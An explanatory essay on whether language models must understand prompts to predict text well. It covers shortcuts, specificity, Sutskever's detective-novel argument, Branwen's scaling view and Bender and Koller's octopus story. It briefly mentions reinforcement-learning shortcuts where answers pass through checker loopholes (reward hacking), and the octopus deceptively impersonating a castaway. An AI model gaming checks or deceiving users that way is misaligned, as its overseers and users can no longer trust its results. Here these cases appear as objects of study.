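# Does Predicting the Next Token Require Understanding the Prompt?

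## Next-token prediction, understanding and shortcuts

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers build one by training a neural network on an enormous body of writing until it predicts the next word well. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all started out this way, and their replies are often long, detailed and correct. Some people argue that a model must understand the text it continues to predict this well, while others argue that a large enough stock of shortcuts would produce the same replies. Both sides tend to use "understand" and "shortcut" loosely, and defining these words makes the disagreement much clearer.

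### Tokens and loss

Before a model processes a text, software cuts it into *tokens*, each a word or a piece of a word. The *prompt* is the text that a user supplies for the model to continue or answer. The model uses the prompt to compute how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. To write a reply, the software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

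During training, the text already contains the true next token, so nobody has to label the data. The penalty at each position is log₂(1/*p*) bits, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Information theorists call this quantity surprise. A token with probability 1/2 has a surprise of 1 bit, one with probability 1/8 has 3 bits, and one with probability 1 has 0 bits. The *loss* is the average surprise over many tokens, and lower is better.

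Using earlier text can improve a model's prediction of some tokens and make no difference to others. Suppose a travel article mentions the Golden Gate, and some paragraphs later comes the sentence "The bridge is in San Francisco." One model gives "San" a probability of 1/8, "Francisco" practically 1, and the full stop 1/2. Its losses on these three tokens are 3, 0 and 1 bits, an average of about 1.33. A second model uses the earlier mention to raise "San" to 1/2, which lowers the average to about 0.67. The whole gain comes from "San". "Francisco" is predictable from "San" alone, so a model with no record of the bridge would predict it just as well.

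Training adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce the loss, but it doesn't constrain how the network does this. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* compares this to evolution, which shaped the human brain by selecting for reproduction, even though a person doing a sum isn't thinking about reproduction. The comparison weakens the claim that a next-token predictor can contain only word statistics. But it doesn't support the claim that a predictor must contain more than that, because the network could also reduce the loss by using shortcuts.

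### Pretraining and reinforcement learning

The first and largest stage of training, *pretraining*, is next-token prediction on a huge body of text. In a later stage, *reinforcement learning*, the model has no given text to match. It writes whole answers, and a scoring procedure rewards the good ones. The score may come from human ratings or from an automatic check that a sum is right or a program runs.

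The argument from prediction applies directly only to pretraining, because its premise is that human writing is hard to predict without understanding it. Reinforcement learning instead rewards correct answers. Current models have been through both stages, so it is hard to credit prediction alone with anything they do. Reinforcement learning also has its own shortcuts. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) counts a chain of reasoning as a shortcut if its answer passes when the prompt contains a hint or the checking program has a loophole, but fails once the experimenters remove the hint or loophole.

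### Three senses of "understanding the prompt"

The least demanding sense of understanding is *robust competence*, which is success that persists when the task varies in ways the model has not met before. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, argue that people have a concept of understanding largely in order to find this kind of competence in others. A passenger wants to know whether the pilot can cope with a bad landing, and a record of smooth ones is little evidence of that. Two students with identical marks may also differ in robust competence. People therefore test for it by asking for the principle behind an answer, posing a "what if" question, or setting a hard case. Similarly, a language model shows robust competence when it replies correctly to prompts unlike anything in its training, and erratic failure under small changes is evidence against it.

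Some philosophers, such as Robert Brandom, whom Queloz and Beckmann cite, equate understanding with practical mastery. Queloz and Beckmann themselves think that understanding explains robust competence, but that such competence can also have other causes, such as Achilles' reflexes in battle. On their account, understanding produces competence through an *internal model*, a structure inside a system that mirrors the relations in its subject matter and that the system uses to produce its outputs. (Such a model also permits shorter descriptions of the data, which is why some theorists equate understanding with compression.) A novice driver may know the rule "pull over if the temperature gauge is in the red", while a mechanic knows how the thermostat, coolant and radiator are connected and can work out what a given repair would do. Queloz and Beckmann think it difficult, "at least for human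 agents", to explain, predict and handle counterfactuals consistently without such a model. The qualification matters because a system with far more memory than any person might pass many of the same probes by other means.

Evidence for an internal model therefore has to come partly from inside the network. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) reviews what interpretability researchers have found there. Its main example is a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet that appears when the input concerns the Golden Gate Bridge, in various languages and even in pictures, and that reaches full strength only for that bridge. This correlation alone is weak evidence, because any good predictor will carry quantities that track the causes of the text. Researchers at Anthropic got stronger evidence by forcing the pattern to ten times its normal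 maximum and then asking the model about its physical form. It replied that it was the bridge. But one such pattern is much less than a model of what a prompt describes. To test for such a model, an experimenter would want to alter the internal record of one fact and check that every reply that depends on it changes to match.

In the most demanding sense, understanding a prompt means grasping what its words refer to in the world. Queloz and Beckmann illustrate the difficulty using Tycho Brahe's catalogue of planetary positions. Kepler's laws shorten the catalogue by capturing how planets move. A stenographer could also shorten it by abbreviating recurring terms, but would learn nothing about where Venus will be next week. Similarly, a model trained on text might have learned the structure of the world that the text describes or only the structure of the writing.

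Philosophers disagree about what would count as evidence of reference. Beckmann and Queloz discuss a family of theories on which an internal state is about the bridge if a history of selection gave it the function of tracking the bridge. Activity in response to something else is then an error. Training is a form of selection, so on these theories a language model's internal states could be about things in the world. But a philosopher who thinks reference needs some contact with the thing itself can accept every finding about the model's internal patterns and still deny that its words refer, however good its replies become.

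### A ladder of shortcuts

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under more demanding conditions. In its toy example, a small network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and moons are always in the other two corners. The network scores well on new pictures made the same way but falls to chance on pictures in which position no longer indicates shape. It had learned to use position instead of shape, and no number of test pictures of the original kind would have revealed this.

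Shortcuts available to a language model form a rough ladder, ordered by how much of the prompt each one uses.

**Ignoring the prompt.** In the worst case, a model gives the same reply whatever the user writes. This used to be a practical problem. In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) looked at a network trained on 20 million exchanges from film subtitles. Its top-ranked answer to "What are you doing?" was "I don't know", and it gave the same answer when asked its name and its age.

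A milder shortcut is to ignore only the part of the input that should decide the answer. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models questions about images without supplying the images. Across six benchmarks, four models kept on average 70 to 80% of their usual accuracy. They also described the missing pictures in detail, down to car number plates, so detail alone does not show that a reply depends on its input. But success on partial input can also come from inferring what is missing, rather than from a shortcut. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) showed models only the answer options, and GPT-5 got 55.7% right on a school science test, well above chance. In some cases the models' written reasoning tried to reconstruct the missing question. The reconstruction matched the real question in 83%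 of those cases when the answer was correct, and in 9% when it was wrong.

Training can produce a model that ignores part of its prompt because doing so may raise the loss only slightly. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) prove that the best possible model that ignores the image has a higher loss than the best model overall, by exactly the amount of information the image carries about the answer, given the question. The proof doesn't depend on anything specific to images, so the result also applies to any part of a text prompt. If a sentence carries an average of a hundredth of a bit of information about the continuation, given the rest of the prompt, the best model that ignores it has a loss only a hundredth of a bit above the optimum. Perfect prediction would require using that sentence, but training produces only very good prediction, which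 does not require it.

**Reacting to keywords.** At the next level, the reply depends on a surface cue such as a word or a familiar sentence pattern. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) report in *Learning the Wrong Lessons* that a model that correctly answers "France" to "Where is Paris located?" also answers "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a meaningless string with the same sequence of parts of speech. They then fine-tuned open models on facts from several subject areas, each with its own sentence pattern. The largest model completed 94% of the facts in their usual pattern, and 93% when antonyms replaced key words. When the same facts appeared in another area's pattern, accuracy fell to 40%. Nonsense still had some effect, since random words in the usual pattern cut the largest model's accuracy to 13%.

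**Retrieving the nearest stored text.** Here the model uses the whole prompt, but only to find similar text in memory, and it replies with that text's continuation. Beckmann and Queloz cite several studies in which language models reproduce passages of their training data word for word. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pupil who does something similar, learning a history chapter by rote and doing very well in an exam on how many elephants Hannibal had. In the extreme case, the model would be a lookup table with a stored answer for every possible prompt.

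The shortcut closest to competence is to combine many narrow rules. Each rule makes certain tokens more likely, and their combined effect is usually right, though no single cue or stored text determines the reply. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) reports that language models do arithmetic with such a "bag of heuristics". One neuron in its tables, for example, responds to results between 4 and 6, and the tokens it promotes most include "5", "005" and "05", but no neuron of this kind does any addition. Enough varied rules would cover a great many new cases, so there is no sharp line between this shortcut and competence. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that a single model mixes such heuristics with more principled mechanisms, so an answer about one task may not hold for another.

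### Specificity in bits

Long, detailed replies that fit the prompt impress people because they would be wrong after almost any other prompt. Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) made this specificity a criterion for judging Google's chatbot Meena in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*. If someone writes "I love tennis", the reply "That's nice" would also fit dozens of other conversations, while "Me too, I can't get enough of Roger Federer!" would not. To show why the criterion was necessary, they wrote a program that answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Human judges found 70% of its replies sensible, more than for a neural chatbot of the time, but none of them specific.

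The *specificity* of a reply that would suit a fraction *q* of prompts is log₂(1/*q*) bits. When all prompts are equally likely, this is also how much a fitting reply reveals about the prompt. *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020) notes that "I don't know" can answer nearly any question, so nobody could guess the question from it. The formula has the same form as functional information, which *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems* defines from the fraction of a system's possible configurations that perform some function. Both measures have the weakness that computing the fraction requires a survey of the whole population. Nobody has such a survey for real prompts, so any figure in bits rests on an assumption about which prompts might have come up.

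A reply that suits one prompt in four carries 2 bits of information, and a reply that suits one in 1,024 carries 10. Suppose a program fixes three replies before it receives any prompts, and each reply suits one prompt in 1,024. If three prompts are then drawn randomly and independently, the chance that all three replies fit is (1/1,024)³, or about one in a billion. Three such replies that all fit therefore almost rule out a program that ignores its prompts.

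They don't rule out anything else. Suppose the 1,024 kinds of prompt are 1,024 topics, each with its own telltale word. A program with a list of those words and one canned reply per word scores 10 bits every time. Its reply about Federer fits "I love tennis," but it gives the same reply to "I can't stand tennis." Specificity measures how much information passed from the prompt to the reply, and a single word can carry all of it.

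Meena's results fit this reading. Its developers trained it only to lower its loss, and across versions of the model, lower loss correlated strongly with replies that judges found more sensible and specific (R² = 0.93). Better prediction took the model beyond the most basic shortcuts, but we can't tell from the correlation how close it came to understanding the prompt.

To rule out a higher rung, a test needs prompts that share the shortcut's cue but call for different replies. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) does this for robots that follow instructions. In training, each task always appears with its own irrelevant visual cue. At test time, the experimenters pair tasks with each other's cues to see whether the robot follows the instruction or the cue. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) plants a signal that matches the right answer throughout training, then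 breaks the link afterwards. Models that wrote out their reasoning step by step then usually gave the planted signal as their answer.

Matched pairs of prompts also limit how often a shortcut can succeed by luck. A rule that responds only to the shared cue treats both prompts in a pair alike. If it gives the first prompt's answer with probability *p*, it can give the second's with probability at most 1 − *p*, so it gets both right with probability at most *p*(1 − *p*), which never exceeds one quarter. Its probability of getting ten independent pairs right is therefore less than one in a million. This limit applies only to rules that treat both prompts alike, so which shortcuts a test excludes depends on the pairs it uses.

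To test for reliance on keywords, it is easy to write pairs of prompts that share a keyword but need different answers, such as "Where is Paris located?" and "What food do they eat in Paris?" To test for retrieval, the tester needs a prompt that closely resembles a well-known text but has a different answer. For example, a system that retrieves the nearest familiar riddle will say that a kilo of feathers weighs the same as half a kilo of lead. A bag of narrow rules is much harder to detect, because the tester does not have a list of the rules and cannot be sure that every rule would treat a given pair of prompts the same way. The best chance of detecting one is to use prompts far outside the range of the training data and to examine the mechanism itself.

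## The detective novel: does predicting well require understanding?

The best-known argument that good prediction requires understanding comes from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist when it released GPT-3 and GPT-4. He made it in October 2022 on the Clearer Thinking podcast, in the episode *What, if anything, do AIs understand?* (2022). In his example, the detective is about to name the culprit on the last page of a mystery novel, so the next word is a name. Sutskever said that a really good predictor might narrow it down to two or three candidates, and that nobody could do this without going deep into the meaning of the book. He repeated the example in March 2023, the day after GPT-4 came out, in a talk with Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia. According to the transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he also said that GPT-4 predicted the next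 word more accurately than its predecessor and therefore understood text better.

Written out in full, the argument has four premises.

1. Next-token training keeps making a model better at predicting text.
2. A model that predicts text well enough will give a high probability to the culprit's name at the end of a detective novel it has never met.
3. The only reliable way to do this is to work out from the clues who committed the crime.
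4. Working that out amounts to understanding the novel.

Conclusion: next-token training, taken far enough, produces a model that understands what it reads.

Sutskever's argument works only if the novel is new to the model, though he did not say so. The ending of a famous mystery appears in reviews and plot summaries as well as in the book, so a model could have memorized it.

Sutskever admitted that understanding is "a bit of a nebulous concept", and he liked the example partly because the probability a model assigns to a name is easy to measure. A model that named the right culprit in one new novel after another would show robust competence, and it is hard to see how it could do so without some internal record of who was where and who was lying. That would still leave open whether its words refer to anything. Sutskever answered that text is a "projection of the world", from which a network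 can recover much of the original. He pointed out that networks trained only on text rate red as closer to orange than to blue, even though they have never seen a colour.

A model might name the culprit without deduction, because detective fiction is formulaic. *Modeling Fair Play in Detective Stories* (2025) notes that classical detective novels follow a remarkably consistent pattern, and that writers have drawn up lists of rules for them. A model that had learned these conventions could discount the obvious suspect and favour someone who appeared early and seemed harmless. By the last page, the detective may also have cleared most of the suspects aloud. Such cues would beat a random guess, but they would not work reliably across many novels. Queloz and Beckmann remark that guessing "the butler" is not enough, since accuracy requires some grasp of the particular facts, lies and motives.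 An experimenter could separate the two methods by rewriting one clue so that it incriminates a different suspect. A model using deduction would then favour the new suspect over the original culprit, whom genre conventions would still favour.

### Predicting an author and being one

A detective novelist decides who committed the crime and then plants the clues, whereas a model predicting the text has only the clues and must infer the culprit from them. The detective novel is therefore a counterexample to the objection some people make that a model trained on human writing can need no more ability than the writers had.

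Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, makes the general point in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting text can be harder than writing it. Suppose a web page lists products of two primes, each followed by the primes themselves. Whoever compiled it only had to multiply, but a predictor has to factor each product, which is impractical when the primes are large. Similarly, scientists writing a results section only have to report what happened, while a predictor has to know the result in advance. AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* gives a medical example. Doctors who don't understand a new disease can still record that a bat farmer came in with a cough and later developed a fever, but predicting such notes accurately would require something like a theory of the disease.

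Writing other texts does require understanding, and predicting them requires at least as much. *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, from If Anyone Builds It, gives the hypothetical example of an interview transcript in which a physics professor thinks silently about a student's question and then answers. To predict a new answer of this kind, a model would have to reproduce the professor's unspoken reasoning.

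All of these examples concern what perfect prediction would require. Yudkowsky grants that GPT will not factor large numbers, as the list of primes would require, yet GPT predicts text very well because hardly any text consists of factored numbers. So a good predictor of text may lack an ability that predicting a particular token requires. A reader replying to *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* similarly objected that what the loss function favours "tells you very little about what the system will do". Yudkowsky answered that he meant the post only to rebut the idea that imitating human text can't make a model smarter than the text. The examples are enough for that, but Sutskever's argument also requires that good predictors will in fact acquire the ability to solve mysteries.

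### What a model learns as its loss falls

The essayist Gwern Branwen gave a reason to expect this in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), written just after OpenAI announced GPT-3. The essay measures loss per character instead of per token. A computer stores an ordinary English character as a byte, which has 256 possible values, so a model that gives every value equal probability has a loss of log₂ 256 = 8 bits. Branwen describes roughly these stages as the loss falls from there.

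| Loss, in bits per character | What the model has learned |
|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing |
| about 5 | How common each letter is, and how often a space comes |
| 3 to 4 | Which words exist, and how punctuation and plurals work |
| under 3 | Which words occur together, such as "Jefferson" and "Washington" |
| about 2 | Enough word order for sentences to start making sense |
| 1 to 2 | Consistent pronouns and imitation of genres; a few sentences at a time sound human |
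| about 0.7 | Human level |

The early gains are large because they come from regularities that affect almost every character. Later gains affect few characters and barely change the average. In one of Branwen's examples, Janelle eats ice cream because "she" (or "he") likes sweet things. The sentence has 73 characters, so a model that picks the pronoun at random loses one bit, or about 0.014 bits per character, although any human reader would notice the mistake. Other errors are rarer, such as describing someone as dead ten sentences after calling them alive. Branwen estimates that these add less than 0.0001 bits per character.

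Branwen summed this up as "The last bits are deepest." Once a model has learned the easy regularities, the remaining gap to human level consists of cases where a person would use logic, common sense or a sense of what other people are thinking. Closing the gap completely would therefore take all of these abilities, and Branwen writes that "nothing less than true understanding will suffice for ideal prediction."

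The idea of measuring human prediction in bits per character goes back to Claude Shannon, who in 1951 had people guess a text letter by letter and counted how many guesses each letter took. More correct first guesses meant a more predictable text, and he used the counts to calculate lower and upper limits on its true unpredictability. *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models* (Teahan and Cleary, 1996) gives these limits as 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. In 1978 Cover and King had people bet on the next letter instead, which gave an upper limit of 1.25. Branwen's figure of 0.7 for human performance is near Shannon's lower limit, which he calculated and did not see anyone achieve.

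Programs that use only the frequencies of character sequences come close to these figures. Branwen quotes a 2011 paper in which Collobert and colleagues note that such programs had reached 1.46 bits. Collobert and colleagues ask whether a model could learn the grammar of English and "the nature of the world" from the roughly 0.2 bits that separated the programs from people.

There is some evidence that models learn in the order Branwen describes. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) cites a finding that larger models are more sensitive to meaning, and less sensitive to the statistics of short word sequences, than smaller models. But this doesn't show that the last bits consist mainly of reasoning, because they also include birthplaces, surnames and other facts that a model can predict only if it has stored them.

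### How much the culprit's name is worth

Suppose a novel has ten suspects, and a model that hasn't followed the plot assigns them equal probability. Its surprise at the culprit's name is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. A model that narrows the field to two, as Sutskever imagined, has a surprise of 1 bit, which saves 2.3 bits. Even a model that is certain of the right name saves only 3.3 bits. Over a novel of 500,000 text characters, that is 0.0000066 bits per character, about two thousand times less than the saving per character from predicting Janelle's pronoun in its short sentence.

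So a model could predict everything else in the book perfectly, choose the culprit at random, and still come within a hundred-thousandth of a bit per character of the best possible loss. This estimate leaves out some of the benefit of solving the mystery, which also helps a reader predict the confession and the explanation of how the crime was done. But even if that reduced the loss by ten times as much as predicting the name does, the total reduction would be less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character. A low average loss is therefore no evidence that a model can solve mysteries. To test that, researchers would have to look at the probability the model gives to the culprit's name.

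Training can respond to a gain that is small on average, because it computes a correction from the surprise at each token. A surprise of 3.3 bits at the culprit's name counts for as much as 3.3 bits anywhere else. But such tokens are rare, and the simplest correction is to make this name more likely at the end of this book, which is memorisation. An adjustment towards deduction would help with other novels as well, but it has to build up over many books with different clues, among the corrections from the hundred thousand or so other tokens in each book.

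Defenders of the argument can reply that keeping track of who knows what, and who has a reason to lie, also helps to predict court reports, gossip, political news and most fiction. If this ability saves a tenth of a bit on each page of 2,000 characters, it saves 25 bits over the novel's 250 pages, more than seven times the saving from predicting the culprit's name. On this view, the model learns to reason about people from ordinary pages and then applies that skill to the last page. Branwen adds that no network could memorise every case in a corpus the size of the internet, so general solutions should eventually replace memorised ones.

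This reply makes it plausible that prediction teaches a model something about motives and lies, but that may not be enough to find the murderer. Predicting an ordinary page takes short inferences, for example that someone who has left the room can't answer a question. Finding the culprit may take twenty such inferences, drawn from clues hundreds of pages apart, and a model that is good at single inferences may not be able to chain that many together. The model also has a limited number of steps to do it in. Yudkowsky observes that people spend hours or days crafting text that GPT-4 must predict in a fixed number of steps per token. Current models can get more steps by writing out their reasoning before they answer, but much of their skill at this comes from reinforcement learning, not from prediction alone.

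### How far back a model can learn to look

The distance between clue and culprit is itself a problem. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) presents a theory that relates the distance over which a model can learn to use tokens to the amount of training text. Correlations between tokens weaken with distance. At a distance of *n* tokens, their strength is roughly *n*^(−β), where β is measured from the text. In a training set of *P* tokens, chance alone produces apparent correlations of about 1/√*P*. A model can learn to use tokens at a given distance only when the real correlation is stronger than this noise. The usable distance therefore grows as *P*^(1/(2β)). If β were 1, a hundred times more text would let a model use tokens ten times as far away.

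A second number, γ, describes how quickly the next token becomes more predictable as a reader sees more of the preceding text. Cagnetta and colleagues measured it as about 0.33 for a collection of short stories and 0.27 for Wikipedia articles. At these values, reading ten times more context removes roughly half of the uncertainty that further context could remove. Together, β and γ predict that the gap between the loss and its floor shrinks in proportion to *P*^(−γ/(2β)), where *P* is the amount of training text. The researchers did not adjust anything in this formula to fit the results, and the losses of networks they trained from scratch followed it closely.

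The theory lends some support to Sutskever's argument, because it implies that connections too faint and distant to learn from one body of text become learnable from a larger one. But it deals with correlations between pairs of tokens, averaged over the whole corpus. Muddy boots in chapter two of a detective novel point to the culprit only through that novel's plot. They don't make any particular surname more likely in chapter thirty of other novels, so we can't use the theory to estimate how much text a model would need to learn to use such clues.

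The theory also makes a smoothly falling loss weaker evidence of understanding. If two statistics of the text are enough to predict the loss curve, the curve would look much the same whether or not the model was solving any mysteries. But the theory does count against the idea that the model uses only the crudest shortcuts. It assumes that a network quickly learns to make good use of all the text within its range. Cagnetta and colleagues expect programs that merely count word sequences to fail at this, because the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length.

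Branwen had already seen the gap between ideal and achieved prediction. He calls the case for pretraining "logically impeccable" but had never found it convincing, because it felt "too much like a magic trick". A model with a low enough loss would have to be intelligent, but nobody could prove that training would get there. It might take more text than exists, or a vastly larger network, or the model might go on absorbing facts forever without learning to reason. GPT-3's ability to pick up new tasks from a few examples in the prompt changed Branwen's mind, since the standard benchmark scores had given little reason to expect it. He still answers "I don't know" to the question of what a further fall in loss would bring.

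Sutskever has since qualified the link between prediction and competence too. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Models had been excellent predictors for years by then, so he evidently did not think that good prediction had given them human-like robustness.

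### Models already predict better than people

Branwen asked how anyone could say that a model didn't understand if it predicted every text as well as a person could. Mahoney's *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation* calls predicting text as well as a human "equivalent to solving the artificial intelligence problem". Branwen and Mahoney both assume that people are very good at predicting text.

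*Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) compared people with language models at guessing the next token. Sixty people read random passages of web text and guessed each token, seeing the right answer after every guess. Over 18,530 guesses, they were right 29% of the time on average, while GPT-3 was right 56% of the time. Even GPT-Neo-125M, which has less than a thousandth as many parameters as GPT-3, did better than every participant. Practice made little difference. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, still scored between 26% and 32%.

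Models are trained to assign accurate probabilities to possible next tokens, not just to guess the likeliest one, so Shlegeris and colleagues ran a second experiment to estimate people's loss. Participants saw a passage and two possible next tokens, one real and one generated by a small model, and said how confident they were in each. People did worse than GPT-2-small, a 2019 model, on this measure too. The estimate is rough because people are poor at assigning accurate probabilities and could choose from only eleven levels of confidence. In the first experiment, unfamiliar tokens may have held people back. When the researchers counted only whole words, the gap narrowed considerably, though the models still did better.

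In the same paper, GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, had a loss of about 3.6 bits per token on text held back from training. At around four characters per token, this is about 0.9 bits per character, which is inside Shannon's range of 0.6 to 1.3. The comparison is crude because the texts are different. Still, this 2021 model had roughly the loss that people once associated with human intelligence, even though models at the time were clearly worse than people at answering questions and writing code.

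Shlegeris and colleagues explain this by distinguishing writing from predicting. A person can write coherently by finding one reasonable continuation, but a predictor has to assign suitable probabilities to all of them. Every habit of style or fact that makes one continuation slightly more likely than another improves its predictions, including many that no reader would notice.

In *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, Oh and Linzen (2025) attribute much of the models' lead to memory. An English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while developers trained Llama 3 on up to 15 trillion. A model is therefore more likely than a person to know that Elvis Presley was born in Tupelo. It also recalls the text it is given almost perfectly, so it can easily retrieve a minor character from many chapters earlier in a novel. Reading times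 support this explanation. People slow down at words they don't expect, and until about 2022, models that predicted text better also predicted these delays better. Since then, models that predict text better have predicted the delays worse. Text is more predictable to the newer models than to readers, and the mismatch is particularly large for proper names, which take factual knowledge to predict. Oh and Linzen describe this evidence as preliminary.

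If they are right, many of the last bits do not depend on deep understanding. Predicting "Tupelo" lowers the loss just as well as a clever inference does. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) argues similarly that the result of Shlegeris and colleagues may reflect the models' wider knowledge and leaves open whether good predictors are bad at planning. Human-level loss is therefore not enough to show understanding. That is a problem for Branwen's version of the argument, but less so for Sutskever's, which depends on a single token, the murderer's name, that is hard to predict because it must be inferred from the story. Nobody in these experiments read a whole mystery and then named the murderer, and a careful human reader might well have done better at that than the models of the time.

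### Prediction and compression

Sutskever also puts his argument in terms of compression. A model that predicts text can be used to compress it by giving each token a code about as many bits long as its surprise, so likely tokens get short codes. Anyone with the same model can then recover the text. The length of the compressed file is almost exactly the model's total surprise, so lowering the loss and compressing the text are the same task. Stored at 8 bits per character, the 500,000-character novel takes up 4 million bits. A model with a loss of 1 bit per character compresses it to 500,000 bits, and one that has also solved the mystery saves another 3.3 bits.

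In the conversation with Huang, Sutskever said that to compress data really well "you must extract all the hidden secrets which exist in it". But Queloz and Beckmann's stenographer, who shortens Brahe's catalogue without learning how planets move, could also shorten a detective novel a lot without knowing who did it. Short codes for the suspects' names, common words and stock phrases about drawing rooms would save far more than 3.3 bits.

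Low loss on unseen text doesn't distinguish such shorthand from Kepler's kind of compression either, because shorthand that suits one English novel will also shorten the next. The two differ in which parts of the new text they shorten. Only a model that has followed the plot will use the clues to encode the culprit's name in fewer bits.

Queloz and Beckmann conclude that compression is the "shadow" of understanding. Understanding produces compression, but other things can produce it too. Sutskever reasons in the opposite direction, from compression to understanding. This is sound for perfect compression, provided that the clues settle who is guilty, because the shortest possible file would have to use them. Real models compress imperfectly, and can easily miss 3.3 bits out of half a million.

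A model that solved mysteries might do so in a way no one could follow. Queloz and Beckmann argue that human understanding takes the form of simple principles partly because people have to demonstrate it to others and pass it on. A detective, for example, has to convince a room full of suspects. Next-token training only rewards a model for giving the right name a high probability. Queloz and Beckmann expect this to lead to "opaque understanding", which predicts well but is too complicated for people to interpret. A model's inability to explain its answer would then be weak evidence that it had guessed, and researchers would have to look inside the network to learn how it reached the name.

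## The octopus: fluent small talk and specific advice

Sutskever used the detective novel to argue that a good enough predictor of text must understand it. In 2020, before he gave that example, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller used a different story to argue that a system could become very good at predicting text without learning what any of it means. In Quanta Magazine (2025), Bender recalls "unending arguments on Twitter" with people who insisted that language models understand. Koller suggested writing a peer-reviewed paper to settle the matter, but Bender says it didn't end the arguments.

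Bender and Koller's 2020 paper on natural language understanding (NLU), *Climbing towards NLU*, distinguishes form from meaning. Form is the observable part of language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language, written as a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is a communicative intent that a speaker can use *e* to convey. Understanding *e* means working out *i*. For example, someone who says "Open the window!" wants a real window opened, and a listener who understands knows this. Bender and Koller use "language model" for any system trained only to predict text. Its training data contain expressions but no intents.

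### Two islands and a cable

In the story, two fluent English speakers, A and B, are stranded alone on separate islands. They exchange messages using telegraphs that earlier visitors left behind, joined by an underwater cable. An extremely intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see either island, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns. In time it can predict with great accuracy how B will reply to A. It also notices that some words occur in similar contexts and may treat them as roughly interchangeable. But it has never seen a coconut and couldn't pick one out from a row of objects.

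Eventually the octopus gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place. Whether A notices depends on what A writes about.

On most evenings the castaways exchange trivial news about their day. Bender and Koller think the octopus could sustain these conversations, because the messages are mainly social and the replies only have to be coherent.

Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends detailed instructions for building one, and asks B how it worked and how to improve it. The octopus can't build the device because it doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to. But it may recognise the message as similar to earlier ones about mangos and nails, to which B often replied "Cool idea, great job!" It sends the same reply, and A may well be satisfied.

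Finally an angry bear chases A, who grabs a couple of sticks and asks B how to make a weapon out of them. The octopus has no idea what A means. Bender and Koller remark that A would discover the deception at this point if the bear didn't reach A first.

### Vague replies and helpful readers

The octopus's task gets harder as A's messages need more specific replies. "Cool idea, great job!" would suit almost any proposal. If A proposes an idea in one of every sixteen messages, the reply has a specificity of log₂ 16 = 4 bits, and the octopus only has to recognise that A is proposing something. If A asks how to fight off a bear with sticks in one message in a million, a reply that suits only that message has a specificity of about 20 bits. These frequencies are invented, but the second reply would be much more specific than the first at any realistic frequencies.

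The catapult message also called for a specific reply, since A had asked for suggestions. A accepts the octopus's vague compliment because, in Bender and Koller's words, A "does all the work" of giving it meaning. People who write English sentences usually mean something by them, so A reads the compliment as B's opinion of this particular catapult. Horoscopes rely on the same habit. "Someone close to you needs your patience this week" would suit nearly everyone, and each reader makes it specific by thinking of a particular person.

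ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966, produced this effect with simple rules. It searched a message for keywords and applied a rule to the words around them. One rule replaced "I am" with "How long have you been" and kept the words that followed. Bender and Koller note that people formed attachments to ELIZA even when they knew it was a program. Its replies could also look specific. "How long have you been unhappy?" suits few messages, but ELIZA produced it by copying "unhappy" from the user. The same rule would turn "I am leaving now" into the nonsensical "How long have you been leaving now?"

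Language models are far more fluent than ELIZA, but fluency is still weak evidence of understanding. According to Branwen, as a model's loss falls, it sounds human for a few sentences at a time well before it keeps its facts straight. When GPT-3's developers asked people to tell its news articles from human ones, participants were right 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. But writing a news article doesn't require replying to anyone, and readers who don't know the events can't check the facts.

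Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, takes up the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between "friendly conversation", in which an ordinary person chats with a system and has no particular reason to doubt it, and "aggressive probing", in which an expert looks for the features of intelligence it lacks. A's small talk is friendly conversation. The bear forces A to probe, even though A does not suspect the octopus.

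### A prediction and a definition

Bender and Koller make two separate claims. They predict that a system trained only on text will fail a sufficiently sensitive test, such as a new and specific request. They also argue from their definition of meaning that such a system hasn't learned meaning, however well it replies, because text contains expressions without the intents behind them.

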